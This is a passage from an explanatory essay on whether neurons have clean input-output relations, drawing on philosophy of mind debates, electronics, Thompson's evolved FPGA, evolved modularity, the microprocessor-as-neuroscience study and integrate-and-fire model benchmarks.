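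Godfrey-Smith adds that metabolism happens at a scale where molecules are in what the biophysicist Peter Hoffman calls a "molecular storm", with water striking each large molecule trillions of times a second. A cell gets things done by biasing this random motion in useful directions. No molecule can be isolated from heat in the way Hanson's argument requires of a signal processor, but the cell still gets a consistent result from vast numbers of mostly meaningless movements. A noisy molecular level can therefore have a much cleaner level above it.

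Godfrey-Smith's stronger objection to clean input-output relations is that a neuron responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus. He regards these changes as raw material for learning, not just noise. Engineers, by contrast, design computers so that merely running them changes them as little as possible. Cao counts a neuron's internal changes as part of its output because they alter its later responses. She also doubts that the whole neuron is always the right unit, because a single dendrite can produce its own spikes and release transmitter locally with little or no effect on the rest of the cell.

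Alex Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, replies that Godfrey-Smith's project fails largely because metabolism is modular. If it is, signalling could depend on metabolism through a limited number of routes, and a description of the neuron would need to include only those.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

A well-known thought experiment assumes that neurons have complete input-output relations. In 1980, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips gradually replacing someone's brain cells, each with exactly the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. He thought the person would probably keep talking as before.

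The philosopher David Chalmers used the same idea to argue about qualia, the felt qualities of experience. In his "fading qualia" case, silicon devices replace the neurons one by one while the person's behaviour stays the same. If experience depended on biological material, it would have to fade or vanish while the person went on insisting that nothing had changed. In "dancing qualia", a silicon backup duplicates the brain's functional organisation, and a switch passes control of the body between the two. On the same assumption, experience would have to change with each switch without the person remarking on it. Chalmers found these outcomes so implausible that he concluded experience depends on functional organisation alone.

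Godfrey-Smith rejects the assumption that behaviour stays the same when devices replace neurons. A device that copies only spikes doesn't release nitric oxide, take up adenosine or change with use as a neuron does. Its neighbours therefore receive different inputs and start to respond differently, and the differences grow as devices replace more neurons. By the end, the person is "a quite different system", and the thought experiment doesn't show what that system feels. *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* likewise argues that the dancing qualia case depends on artificial neurons of this idealised kind.

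Chalmers partly answers this by pointing out that neurons are noisy, so on any one occasion a substitute only has to respond within the range the original might have produced. This works for random errors but not for errors that all the substitutes share. In the earlier example of 100 noisy neurons carrying the same signal, averaging cuts the typical error from about 1.7 to about 0.17. If every substitute's output is too low by 1, no single response looks unusual, but the average is also too low by 1, which is almost six times its normal error. Leaving out a chemical that affects all 100 neurons could easily cause a shared error like this.

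If the devices may copy the extra channels too, Chalmers's argument works again, because he can stipulate that the neighbours receive everything they used to. Cao can still doubt that anyone could build such a device. It would have to exchange gases with blood vessels, respond to dozens of chemicals and remodel itself, all within the space of a cell, and perhaps only something very like a cell could do that. Godfrey-Smith doesn't insist on particular molecules, and he allows that someone might create living activity artificially, but he thinks this would require a different approach from today's AI and robotics.

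A simulation of a whole brain avoids part of the difficulty because a simulated neuron doesn't have to release real nitric oxide, as a chip among living neurons does. It only has to change a number that its simulated neighbours take as input. The extra channels become explicit inputs, and the objection becomes a question of how many there are and how finely a model has to represent them. Cao warns that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a massive amount of computing. That is a strong reason not to simulate a brain molecule by molecule, but it doesn't rule out tracking concentrations.

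Cao doubts that everything a typical brain does in ordinary life could be duplicated, but she is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities tested under restricted conditions, which involve far fewer of the brain's functional properties. She also discusses the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the stable patterns in living tissue to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air in it changes. Chirimuuta expects to find these patterns at some middle scale, not in single cells or even small circuits. Cao is less sure that descriptions at that scale exist. If they do, an investigator could find clean components in a brain even though all its neurons are thoroughly entangled with their chemistry.

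### Software without hardware

Euan McLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses both Cao and Wimsatt to argue against simulating minds. His target is the claim that a computer small enough to fit on Earth, running a simplified simulation of a brain at normal speed, would have the same conscious experience as that brain. For this to be true, he says, there must be a description of the brain that meets three conditions:

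1. It is simple enough to run on such a computer.
2. It is causally closed, so that its present state and a limited set of outside inputs are enough to predict its later states, without any lower-level details.
3. It captures everything about the brain's conscious experience.

Causal closure is roughly cleanness applied to the whole brain. The variables in a description of the brain are its declared inputs, and the description is not closed if hidden inputs from a lower level affect what happens next. McLean's first candidate description is a network of spiking neurons with about 10¹⁵ parameters, which he considers simple enough but not closed.

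McLean gives two evolutionary reasons to expect that brains don't separate software from hardware. Computers separate them so that different machines can run the same program, but a brain never has to run another brain's program. Separation also uses more energy, and he notes that neuromorphic computers, whose hardware more closely matches their software, can be 10,000 times as energy-efficient as ordinary processors. He then imagines two programmers. Alice adds each new feature to her code as a separate module, while Bob, in a hurry, inserts lines wherever they will work. McLean thinks natural selection produces code like Bob's and tangles up the hardware as well.

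The neuroscientist Romain Brette also denies that brains have separate software. In *Brains as computers*, he quotes Anthony Bell's observation that engineers design a computer's physical set-up "not to interfere with its logical set-up". He argues that synaptic strengths could be called the brain's program only if they could be separated from a fixed set of processes that act on them, and that a living brain has no such set. In his 2026 book, *The Brain, In Theory*, he contrasts the weights of an artificial network, which the modeller sets and leaves fixed while the network runs, with the brain's synaptic strengths, which change as part of the process.

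These arguments show that brains aren't programmable the way computers are, but a device can have clean parts without being programmable. A mechanical clock can't be reprogrammed, yet each of its gears has a simple relation to the next. McLean is right that brains gain nothing from swappable programs, but Hanson expected isolation because stray physical effects would otherwise corrupt the signals. Preventing that corruption would benefit even a brain that only ever ran one program, and whether selection favored isolation would depend on how that benefit compared with the energy isolation requires.

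McLean also uses physiological evidence, taking Cao's list of ATP's roles and asking whether a model could replace the molecule with its average density. If fluctuations in ATP affect spiking, the averaged model isn't closed, because it omits something that affects its results. If the model includes the fluctuations, it must also include whatever affects the movement of ATP, such as electromagnetic fields, ion channels and thermal fluctuations, so it keeps growing.

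### Replies to McLean

In the comments on McLean's post, Charlie Steiner objected that no interesting system is causally closed. A wiring fault in his laptop affected its behaviour, though nobody would include the fault in an abstract model of the laptop. McLean accepted that closure comes in degrees and said that brains have less of it than people might expect. The argument then depends on how much other mechanisms influence spiking, which a list of those mechanisms doesn't show.

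Rafael Harth objected that leaving out ATP might merely remove a source of error, or change a few spikes in a brain with plenty of redundancy. He wanted evidence of a mechanism that plays a major computational role, not just any role. Seth Herd, who described a 23-year career in computational neuroscience, said that he had considered many such mechanisms and still largely believed that the essential one is signaling between neurons. In his view, most of the others maintain or regulate those signals. He argued that if consciousness needed every detail, an external magnetic field or a disturbed balance of salts would knock people out. Patients do stay awake in the magnetic fields of hospital scanners, which supports his argument. The evidence from salts is mixed, because people tolerate small disturbances but a severe shortage of sodium can cause a coma.

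McLean answered that each mechanism might be doubtful, but there were so many that at least one probably mattered. If there are 40 candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of being important, the chance that at least one is important is 87%. But the expected number of important ones is only two, so the model would probably need just a couple of additions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that McLean also needs to show that the mechanisms that matter take a lot of computation to simulate.

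A rough count suggests that including some extra influences would add few variables to the model. A human brain's volume is about 1.2 litres, or 1.2 × 10¹² cubes 10 micrometres across. Tracking one chemical's concentration in every cube would add only about 0.1% to McLean's 10¹⁵ parameters. With cubes 1 micrometre across, it would roughly double the total. Simulating fast diffusion on a fine grid also requires very short time steps, so the amount of computation could rise much more than the number of variables. McLean's regress stops where the next influence is too weak to matter, and only measurements can show where that is.

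Steven Byrnes argued against demanding exact prediction. He imagined a building manager tossing a coin to set the thermostat to either 20°C or 20.1°C. The tiny difference in brain temperature would change how a few synapses released their chemicals, and the effects would spread until Byrnes was having completely different thoughts in the two cases. He might even make a different decision on a question where he was undecided, but he would still be himself. He compared this to the video game Super Mario 64, which remains recognisably the same game on chips that round numbers differently, although the same button presses will eventually lead to different results.

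McLean defined a simulation as a program that gives the correct later state for every starting state. By that standard, no practical model could simulate Byrnes's brain without knowing the temperature to a fraction of a degree. A more reasonable test is whether the model produces the same range of later states with about the same probabilities, and also reproduces the stable things Byrnes cares about, such as his memories, skills and goals. A model could pass this test if it left out hidden inputs that only shuffle the order of his thoughts, but not if it left out one that slowly changed what he remembered or wanted.

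McLean was strict because, he argued, if a conscious experience simply is the running of a program, then the program should contain every detail of the experience. Harth thought McLean and Byrnes were partly talking past each other, because McLean assumes that there is an objective fact about what a system experiences, while Byrnes, as Harth read him, sees consciousness as only an intuitive model.

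### Behaviour and consciousness

The philosopher Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arranges the main positions by how much a machine would have to share with a person to have the same kind of mind:

| Position | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Dispositions to behave |
| Input-output functionalism | How the brain's motor outputs depend on its sensory inputs |
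| Mainstream functionalism | The detailed neuron-level processing throughout the brain |
| Organicism | The biological processes themselves |

An input-output functionalist has little need for neurons with clean input-output relations. On this view, only the signals arriving from the senses and leaving for the muscles matter, and the wiring in between could be anything. Neurons without such relations would make it harder to build an artificial brain by copying a natural one, but a brain built in some other way would do just as well. Pelczar defends a version of this view and concludes that conscious machines are closer than most people realise. Wimsatt would probably disagree, since he criticised "interface determinism", his term for the assumption that only what crosses a system's boundary matters.

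The standard test case is Blockhead, an imaginary machine named after the philosopher Ned Block. In Pelczar's version, a computer replaces someone's brain and runs an enormous set of spreadsheets. It looks up the current state of the senses in one column, sends the muscles the command in the next column, and then opens the sheet specified in the third. The body behaves as before. Each step has a clean input-output relation, but the system as a whole is extremely illegible. Input-output functionalists think Blockhead has a mind, while mainstream functionalists think it doesn't. Nobody could build one to settle the disagreement, because with only 1,000 on/off sensors, each sheet would need about 10³⁰¹ rows, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

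Whether neurons have clean input-output relations matters much more to mainstream functionalists, who need to say which internal organisation a machine must reproduce. Clean relations would give them a natural reason to stop at the level of the neuron, because the machine could match each neuron's input-output relation and ignore the chemistry behind it. If the relations aren't clean, functionalists must either include the hidden inputs or explain why those inputs don't count. Godfrey-Smith includes them. He remains a kind of functionalist but thinks the functions that matter are much finer-grained than philosophers usually suppose.

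Like organicists, Cao doubts that a non-biological brain would do, but Pelczar distinguishes her view from Block's. Block thinks biology may contribute something to consciousness beyond the functions it performs, so even a perfect functional copy of a neuron might leave out what matters. For Cao, biology matters only because nothing else can perform the same functions, so a device that did perform them all would answer her objection, though not Block's.

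Researchers can investigate the dispute about behaviour by blocking nitric oxide or silencing astrocytes and measuring what changes, or by adding these channels to a model and checking whether its predictions improve. Consciousness is harder to test. A commenter called TAG pointed out under McLean's post that asking a simulation whether it is conscious wouldn't help, because a functional duplicate would probably answer yes whether or not it felt anything.

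## What electronics and simulated evolution show about clean components

Hanson's argument relies on the example of hardware engineers, who do build parts with clean input-output relations. They do this with specific techniques, each of which has a drawback. Experiments in which a selection process designs the circuit give some idea of how much cleanness selection produces by itself, because no engineer has to understand the design.

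### How engineers keep parts clean

Digital gates have to meet a stricter standard for the voltages they send than for the voltages they accept. In transistor-transistor logic, for decades a standard family of 5-volt chips, the guaranteed limits are:

| Signal | Voltage a gate sends | Voltage the next gate accepts | Noise margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most 0.4 V | At most 0.8 V | 0.4 V |
| 1 | At least 2.4 V | At least 2.0 V | 0.4 V |

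Suppose a gate sends the weakest permitted 1, at 2.4 volts, and interference on the wire takes away 0.3 volts. The next gate receives 2.1 volts, still treats it as a 1, and sends out at least 2.4 volts. This removes the error, and the same correction can happen at each of the next thousand gates. In a chain of amplifiers that only copied their input, losing 0.3 volts per stage would reduce the signal to zero in eight stages. But if interference between two gates takes away 0.5 volts, the second gate receives 1.9 volts, and its output is not guaranteed.

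Restricting a wire to two standard voltages reduces the information it can carry. If a receiver could distinguish voltages 0.1 volts apart, a wire running from 0 to 5 volts could carry any of 51 levels, or about 5.7 bits, while a digital wire carries one bit. Nerve fibres regenerate a spike at full size along its route, which similarly keeps the signal clean but prevents the spike's size from carrying graded information. But the timing of a spike and the graded voltages in a dendrite have no such pair of standard values to return to.

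Engineers must also keep a part's output from changing when they connect something to it. Two 10,000-ohm resistors in series across a 5-volt supply give 2.5 volts at their midpoint. Connecting a 10,000-ohm device from that midpoint to ground lowers the voltage to 1.67 volts. The usual remedy is a buffer, an amplifier that draws almost no current from the part before it and drives the part after it from its own power supply. A buffer with an input resistance of 10 million ohms lowers the midpoint voltage by only about a thousandth of a volt.

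Living cells have the same problem. Biologists call it retroactivity, a term that *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* traces to the electrical idea of a load. Domitilla Del Vecchio, Alexander Ninfa and Eduardo Sontag worked out the case of a protein that controls other genes by binding to their DNA. Let X be the concentration of free protein, k the rate at which the cell makes it and δ the rate at which free protein breaks down. Before anything downstream binds it:

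dX/dt = k − δX

Now add binding sites at a total concentration p, half of which are full when X equals K. If binding is fast and protects the protein from breakdown, then:

dX/dt = (k − δX) / (1 + (p/K) / (1 + X/K)²)

With p at nine times K and X still small, the denominator is 10, so the protein's level changes a tenth as fast as before. It still settles at k/δ. An experimenter who measured only the final level would miss the input from downstream, which affects only the timing. Del Vecchio, Ninfa and Sontag proposed that cells could insulate such parts as an electronic buffer does, with high amplification and strong negative feedback. Cells could do this, for example, through fast, energy-consuming cycles that attach phosphate groups to proteins and remove them.

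*Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks* lists several ways besides loading in which a genetic module's surroundings change its behaviour, including competition for shared resources, effects on the cell's growth and unknown regulatory interactions. *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* calls biological systems "quasi-modular", which is close to Simon's near-decomposability. Chemical synapses partly buffer neurons from one another, because the receiving cell draws no current from the sender. At electrical synapses, neurons do load one another, because current passes directly between cells.

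### Reliable groups of unreliable parts

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann studied how to build reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail. The simplest method is to run three copies of a part and take a majority vote. If each copy fails independently with probability p and the vote itself is perfect, the group fails only when at least two copies do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

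For p = 1%, the result is about 0.03%, which is more than thirty times better than a single part.

The 0.03% failure rate assumes that the voting device never fails and that the three copies fail independently. If the voting device also fails 1% of the time, the group fails 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than one part alone. Von Neumann addressed this by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires and restoring the majority with many unreliable voters, so that the result never depended on a single device. If a shared fault disables all three copies 0.1% of the time, the group's failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.13%, even with a perfect voter.

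Redundancy can also mislead an investigator who studies damage. If one copy is permanently wrong, the group fails about 2% of the time. In a short experiment, the investigator could easily miss the difference and conclude that the copy did nothing.

Thompson suggested in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* that artificial evolution could produce fault tolerance without deliberate duplication. One of his test cases was a robot controller that looked up its next state in a table in memory. Gordon and Bentley explain in *On Evolvable Hardware* that each bit of that memory was also a bit of the controller's artificial genome, so a stuck bit had much the same effect as a mutation. Selection tends to settle on genomes whose mutants also do well, which should make the controller tolerant of stuck bits as a side effect. The evolved controller was quite robust, but Thompson had no comparable controllers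 designed another way, so he couldn't test whether evolution had made it so.

### Thompson's evolved chip

Thompson's best-known experiment dropped nearly all the engineers' precautions. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes conventional design as breaking a system into parts, restricting how the parts interact and repeating this at higher levels, because nobody can solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Evolution can select circuits by what they do, without solving any equations.

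He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by changing the bits in a memory. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. The circuits evolved in a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, without a clock or other timing components. Each cell responds within 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 100,000 or 1,000,000 nanoseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible.

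The run started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a circuit. A computer loaded every string onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the difference in average output voltage between the tones. It then bred the next generation from the better scorers. The best of the original 50 gave a constant 5 volts whichever tone was played. By generation 220 the best circuit was roughly copying its input to its output, and around generation 4,100 the last stray spikes disappeared. The run took two to three weeks.

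To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many cell outputs as he could at constant values without harming performance. Thirty-two cells remained. Some had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet fixing them still made the circuit perform worse. Fixing those in one corner had a small effect, such as an occasional unwanted pulse. Fixing another degraded performance severely, although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected interactions through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A description that listed only the wires into each cell would therefore have missed inputs that the circuit needed.

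Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), the popular account Byrnes relied on, exaggerates how strange the chip was. It puts the number of working gates at 37 and reports that disabling any one of five disconnected cells left the circuit unable to tell the tones apart.

Later probing gave a partial explanation. When the input goes high, every feedback loop breaks except the one that supplies the output, and the gates in the broken loops settle at fixed values within about 20 nanoseconds. The output loop also settles into a constant state. Nothing then changes until the pulse ends, 50 or 500 microseconds after it began. Within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output is correct for its length. Some physical variable must have kept a trace of the pulse's duration while all the gates were still. It may have been charge slowly building up or draining away somewhere in the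 silicon, but the probing didn't identify it, and neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. The disconnected cells lie along wires whose delays the circuit depends on. The later stages, which turn the trace into a steady output, were quite understandable. Byrnes's guess that evolved mechanisms can be practically inscrutable fits the timing mechanism but not the rest of the circuit.

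The circuit worked across the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved. At 43°C its output flickered during the high tone, and at 23.5°C during the low one. When Thompson moved the design to another region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Gordon and Bentley report that the design didn't transfer reliably to other chips either.

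Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found the same dependence in modern chips. They evolved an oscillator on one chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. A simple oscillator they designed by hand, also without a clock, ranged only from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz across four chips. This suggests that the chips were fairly similar and that the evolved circuit was sensitive to small differences between them.

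### Selection across many chips

Thompson's circuits had evolved on a single chip, so selection did not penalize them for relying on its quirks. He therefore evolved the final population further on five chips, held at the extremes of temperature, supply voltage and other conditions that he wanted the circuit to tolerate. According to Gordon and Bentley, a degree of robustness evolved in four cases out of five. Only testing the cells separately could show whether they had become insensitive to the conditions or whether their errors cancelled, as in Harrison's pendulum.

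A circuit evolved under one fixed condition can work poorly under others. Tech Briefs describes an AND gate evolved for 27°C whose spurious response grew as engineers heated it towards 180°C. The engineers evolved a new gate for the higher temperature. Circuits evolved in simulation can also depend on flaws in the simulator. Gordon and Bentley mention circuits that worked in simulation but nobody could build, because the simulator allowed unrealistically large currents.

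Natural selection resembles the experiment with five chips more than the original one. Genes have to build a working brain in many bodies, with different combinations of other genes and different accidents of growth, so selection should remove an inherited circuit that works only in one animal's tissue. This supports Hanson's expectation that each type of cell has a description that holds across individuals. But learning happens inside a single brain. A synapse that changes according to results could compensate for, or rely on, a peculiarity of the cells around it, much as Thompson's first circuit relied on its patch of silicon. Copying what a person has learned might then require measuring individual cells.

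### When selection produces modules

Other researchers have evolved simulated networks whose units are clean from the start, so the remaining question is whether the units form separable groups. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved circuits of simple logic gates. One of their goals was to compute (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W), where XOR is the exclusive-or described earlier. Every 20 generations they switched between this goal and (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W).

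The switch changes the correct output for 8 of the 16 possible inputs. A circuit that computes each XOR in a separate module can adapt by changing only the part that combines them, whereas a circuit without such modules may need changes throughout. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* summarises the results. Under a constant goal, evolution usually produced non-modular networks, and even a network that started out modular quickly lost that structure. When the goals varied but kept the same sub-goals, the networks evolved a module for each sub-goal. Varying goals could also speed up evolution. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) reproduced this effect in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

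It is uncertain how often changing environments produce modularity in nature. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some types of network. In a simulation of hosts and parasites, *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* found no increase in modularity at any setting, even when only half of the relevant genes faced a changing target. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questions an earlier finding that bacterial species from more variable habitats have more modular metabolic networks.

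Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a selection pressure that doesn't require a changing environment. They evolved small neural networks to detect whether the left and right halves of a grid of eight on/off pixels both contained a pattern of interest. One condition selected only for accuracy over all 256 inputs. The other also selected for shorter total wiring, though this second criterion counted only a quarter of the time. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

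They measured modularity as Q, the share of connections inside modules minus the share expected by chance. A network of two equal, unconnected halves scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if each half counts as a module.

| Result | Performance only | Performance and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with units that perfectly solved each half of the task | 0% | 39% |
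| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 65 | 3 |

Perfect networks existed at both high and low levels of modularity, so selection for performance alone did not favour the modular ones. The perfect networks with the least wiring were modular, so a penalty on wiring pushed the population towards them. In a follow-up, *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) found that the same penalty also produced modules within modules.

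Wiring does use energy in brains, and Clune and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that nervous systems keep the total length of their wiring short. This weakens McLean's argument that saving energy favours entanglement. Saving energy might favour using one molecule for several jobs, as he says, but also favour fewer connections between distant groups of cells. Researchers have tried similar pressures when training artificial networks.

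A module in the wiring needn't correspond to a module in the task. Clune and colleagues also used a problem that required information from all eight pixels together and couldn't be naturally split in half. Penalizing wiring raised modularity there too, though less. Even on the divisible task, 61% of the runs that penalized wiring produced no pair of units that perfectly answered the two sub-questions. A neuroscientist who found densely connected clusters in a brain would have some reason to treat them as candidate components, but would still have to test what they did.

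Selection can also separate functions when the same genes must do several things. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules arise when organisms need a new pattern of gene activity and must keep an old one, as when different tissues develop from the same genome. In simulations of this kind, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that a standardised modularity score rose from −0.16 to 2.46 after selection for a second pattern, and rose more in networks with fewer connections. Brains have to keep old abilities while adding new ones, so this pressure seems at least as likely to act on them as pressure from goals that vary in a modular way.

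### A clean chip under neuroscience's methods

A system can have clean parts arranged in neat modules, and the people studying it can still fail to understand it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, of an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip's silicon and traced its wiring, which allowed a simulation to record the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording studied three "behaviours", the start-up sequences of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

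Electrical engineers already have a satisfying explanation of such a chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the methods would lead to anything like this explanation.

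They began by disabling one transistor at a time. This had no effect for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for another 1,560, and stopped one or two games for the remaining 385. Those 385 perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game's start-up needs and another's doesn't, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

Next they counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve. A few transistors showed strong tuning, but none of the five examples they presented had any direct role in setting brightness. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

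The other methods found real structure without revealing how the chip computes:

- **Wiring analysis** sorted the transistors into several types, although physically the chip has only one. The types partly reflected circuit roles, such as storing a state or inverting a signal.
- **Correlations** between pairs of transistors were very weak, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch together.
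- **Average activity in small regions** had rhythms much like those in brain recordings. They were by-products of the computation.
- **Granger causality**, which tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results. It missed the influence in the other direction.
- **Dimensionality reduction**, which summarises many signals with a few, recovered six components from the Space Invaders recording. Some closely followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory.

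One objection is that a game is a poor experiment because it uses nearly everything on the chip, so a failure to start shows little about what the missing transistor did. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have been more informative with a program that repeated one arithmetic operation, but they add that neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that uses only one function of the brain. Good experimenters still try to isolate functions, and they combine methods and follow up surprising results. The study is therefore better evidence against applying standard analyses mechanically than against neuroscience as a whole.

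A related complaint is that single transistors are the wrong components to study. An engineer would examine registers and adders, and the effect of disabling the whole graphics chip would be much easier to understand than the effect of disabling one transistor. Jonas and Kording accept that larger lesions might roughly separate functions, but reply that locating a function is only the beginning of understanding it. They are more hopeful about starting with a hypothesis. Someone who already understood binary numbers could look for an adder, isolate the region and control its inputs. That works only if somebody can guess the right kind of component, which is easier for a machine that people designed.

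Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from processors to brains, because neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than a transistor's three terminals, and work at the same time in very large numbers. But most of the differences they list should make the chip easier to analyse, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to do better on a brain. *A dynamical perspective* takes their result as a warning for the study of gene regulation too, and recommends recording how cells change over time and combining those recordings with large numbers of interventions.

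The study is more encouraging for emulation than for explanation. The enthusiasts' simulation runs the original games because it has a complete wiring diagram and an accurate rule for each transistor, and it would run them just as well if nobody knew what a register was. As Jonas and Kording point out, neuroscientists have no such rule for neurons, and even a perfect map of a brain's connections wouldn't supply one.

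## Predicting the output of single neurons

Neuroscientists have approximate rules for neurons, though none is as exact as the rule for a transistor. The simplest in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, based on work Louis Lapicque published in 1907. It ignores the cell's shape and treats the neuron as a leaky container that fills with electric charge.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire model

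Let I be the current entering the cell, V the voltage across its membrane and E the voltage at rest. R is the membrane's resistance, and C is its capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. Then:

C × dV/dt = I − (V − E)/R

When V reaches a threshold Θ, the model emits a spike and V returns to E. The model cannot fire again for a few milliseconds.

Suppose a cell has a resistance R of 100 megohms, a capacitance of 200 picofarads, a resting voltage E of −70 millivolts and a threshold of −50 millivolts. A steady current of 0.3 nanoamps raises its voltage V by about 1.5 millivolts in the first millisecond. The leak, (V − E)/R, grows as V rises and slows the increase to 1 millivolt per millisecond at −60 millivolts. V reaches the threshold after about 22 milliseconds. If the pause after each spike lasts 3 milliseconds, the cell fires 40 times a second. At half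 the current it never fires, because the leak cancels the input at −55 millivolts, below the threshold.

Five numbers (R, C, E, Θ and the length of the pause) describe the whole cell. Real neurons also change after they fire, and Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, tested versions of the model that allow for this. The fullest version adds two currents and two shifts in the threshold:

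C × dV/dt = I + I₁ + I₂ − (V − E)/R

Spike when V > Θ + Θₛ + Θᵥ

I₁ and I₂ represent the slow after-effects of ion channels. Each spike changes them, and they then fade at different rates. Each spike also raises Θₛ, which makes the next spike harder to trigger until the rise fades. Θᵥ depends on the recent voltage, so the threshold rises when the voltage approaches it slowly. After a spike, V returns to a value that depends on the voltage just before it. The four added variables are hidden states, but each follows a short rule, so the only declared input is still the current.

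### Scores on real neurons

In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex to test how consistently the cells responded. When the current was constant, the spike times soon diverged across trials, but when it fluctuated as synaptic input does, the spikes recurred at the same times to within about a millisecond.

The integrate-and-fire model helps explain the difference. In the example above, V is rising by only 0.5 millivolts per millisecond when it reaches the threshold, so 0.5 millivolts of noise shifts the spike by about a millisecond. That shift moves every later spike, and after 25 spikes the typical error is about 5 milliseconds. A sudden surge of current might drive V through the threshold ten times as fast, which would cut the shift to 0.1 milliseconds. The next surge then realigns the spike times across trials.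 The mechanism that turns current into spikes is therefore quite clean when the input is realistic.

Teeter and colleagues measured how well models could predict the output of single neurons. They recorded 645 neurons from 16 genetically labelled lines in slices of visual cortex from adult mice. They injected randomly fluctuating currents into each cell for three seconds at a time, with averages of 75%, 100% and 125% of what the cell needed to fire. They fitted the models mainly to one random current and tested them on a second one, which each cell received at least twice.

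| Version of the model | Cells | Median score, all cells | Inhibitory cells | Excitatory cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic model | 645 | 70.2% | 74.7% | 68.0% |
| 2. Basic model with new reset and Θₛ | 254 | 67.7% | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| 3. Basic model with I₁ and I₂ | 645 | 72.4% | 80.7% | 67.5% |
| 4. Versions 2 and 3 combined | 254 | 75.9% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| 5. Version 4 with Θᵥ | 253 | 77.6% | 84.1% | 74.8% |

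To calculate the score of 70.2%, the team compared spike trains at a resolution of 10 milliseconds and measured how much of the variance in the cell's response the model explained. They then divided this by how much of the variance in one repeat of the cell's response another repeat explained, so the score measures legibility and leaves out the cell's own noise. It is not the percentage of spikes the model got right. The score is slightly inflated because the team dropped neurons for which a model scored below 20% on the training current.

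The richer versions help, but the gain of about seven points comes partly from a change of sample, because only some cells received the extra test pulses that versions 2, 4 and 5 require. Version 2 scored worse than the basic model even though it tracked the voltage between spikes better. Teeter and colleagues had fitted most parameters to the voltage and tuned only the threshold to match spike times. Much more detailed models, with branching dendrites and realistic ion channels, scored 65.1% or 69.3% for cells in the same database, depending on the type of dendrite. Their builders hadn't tuned them to spike times, so these scores don't show that the detail is useless.

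For some cells, the five numbers in the basic model are nearly enough to predict their output. For neurons from a line that marks fast-firing inhibitory cells, the median score was 93.1% with the basic model and 96.9% with version 4.

Hanson expected each type of cell to have its own signal-processing model. When Teeter and colleagues grouped neurons by the parameters of version 4, excitatory and inhibitory cells mostly separated, and a few finer classes emerged. But the overall agreement between these groups and the genetic lines was only about 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lines are an imperfect guide to cell type, since even groups based on gene activity matched them at only 0.30. Still, copying particular neurons would probably require measuring some parameters cell by cell.

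### Rules that shift with the input

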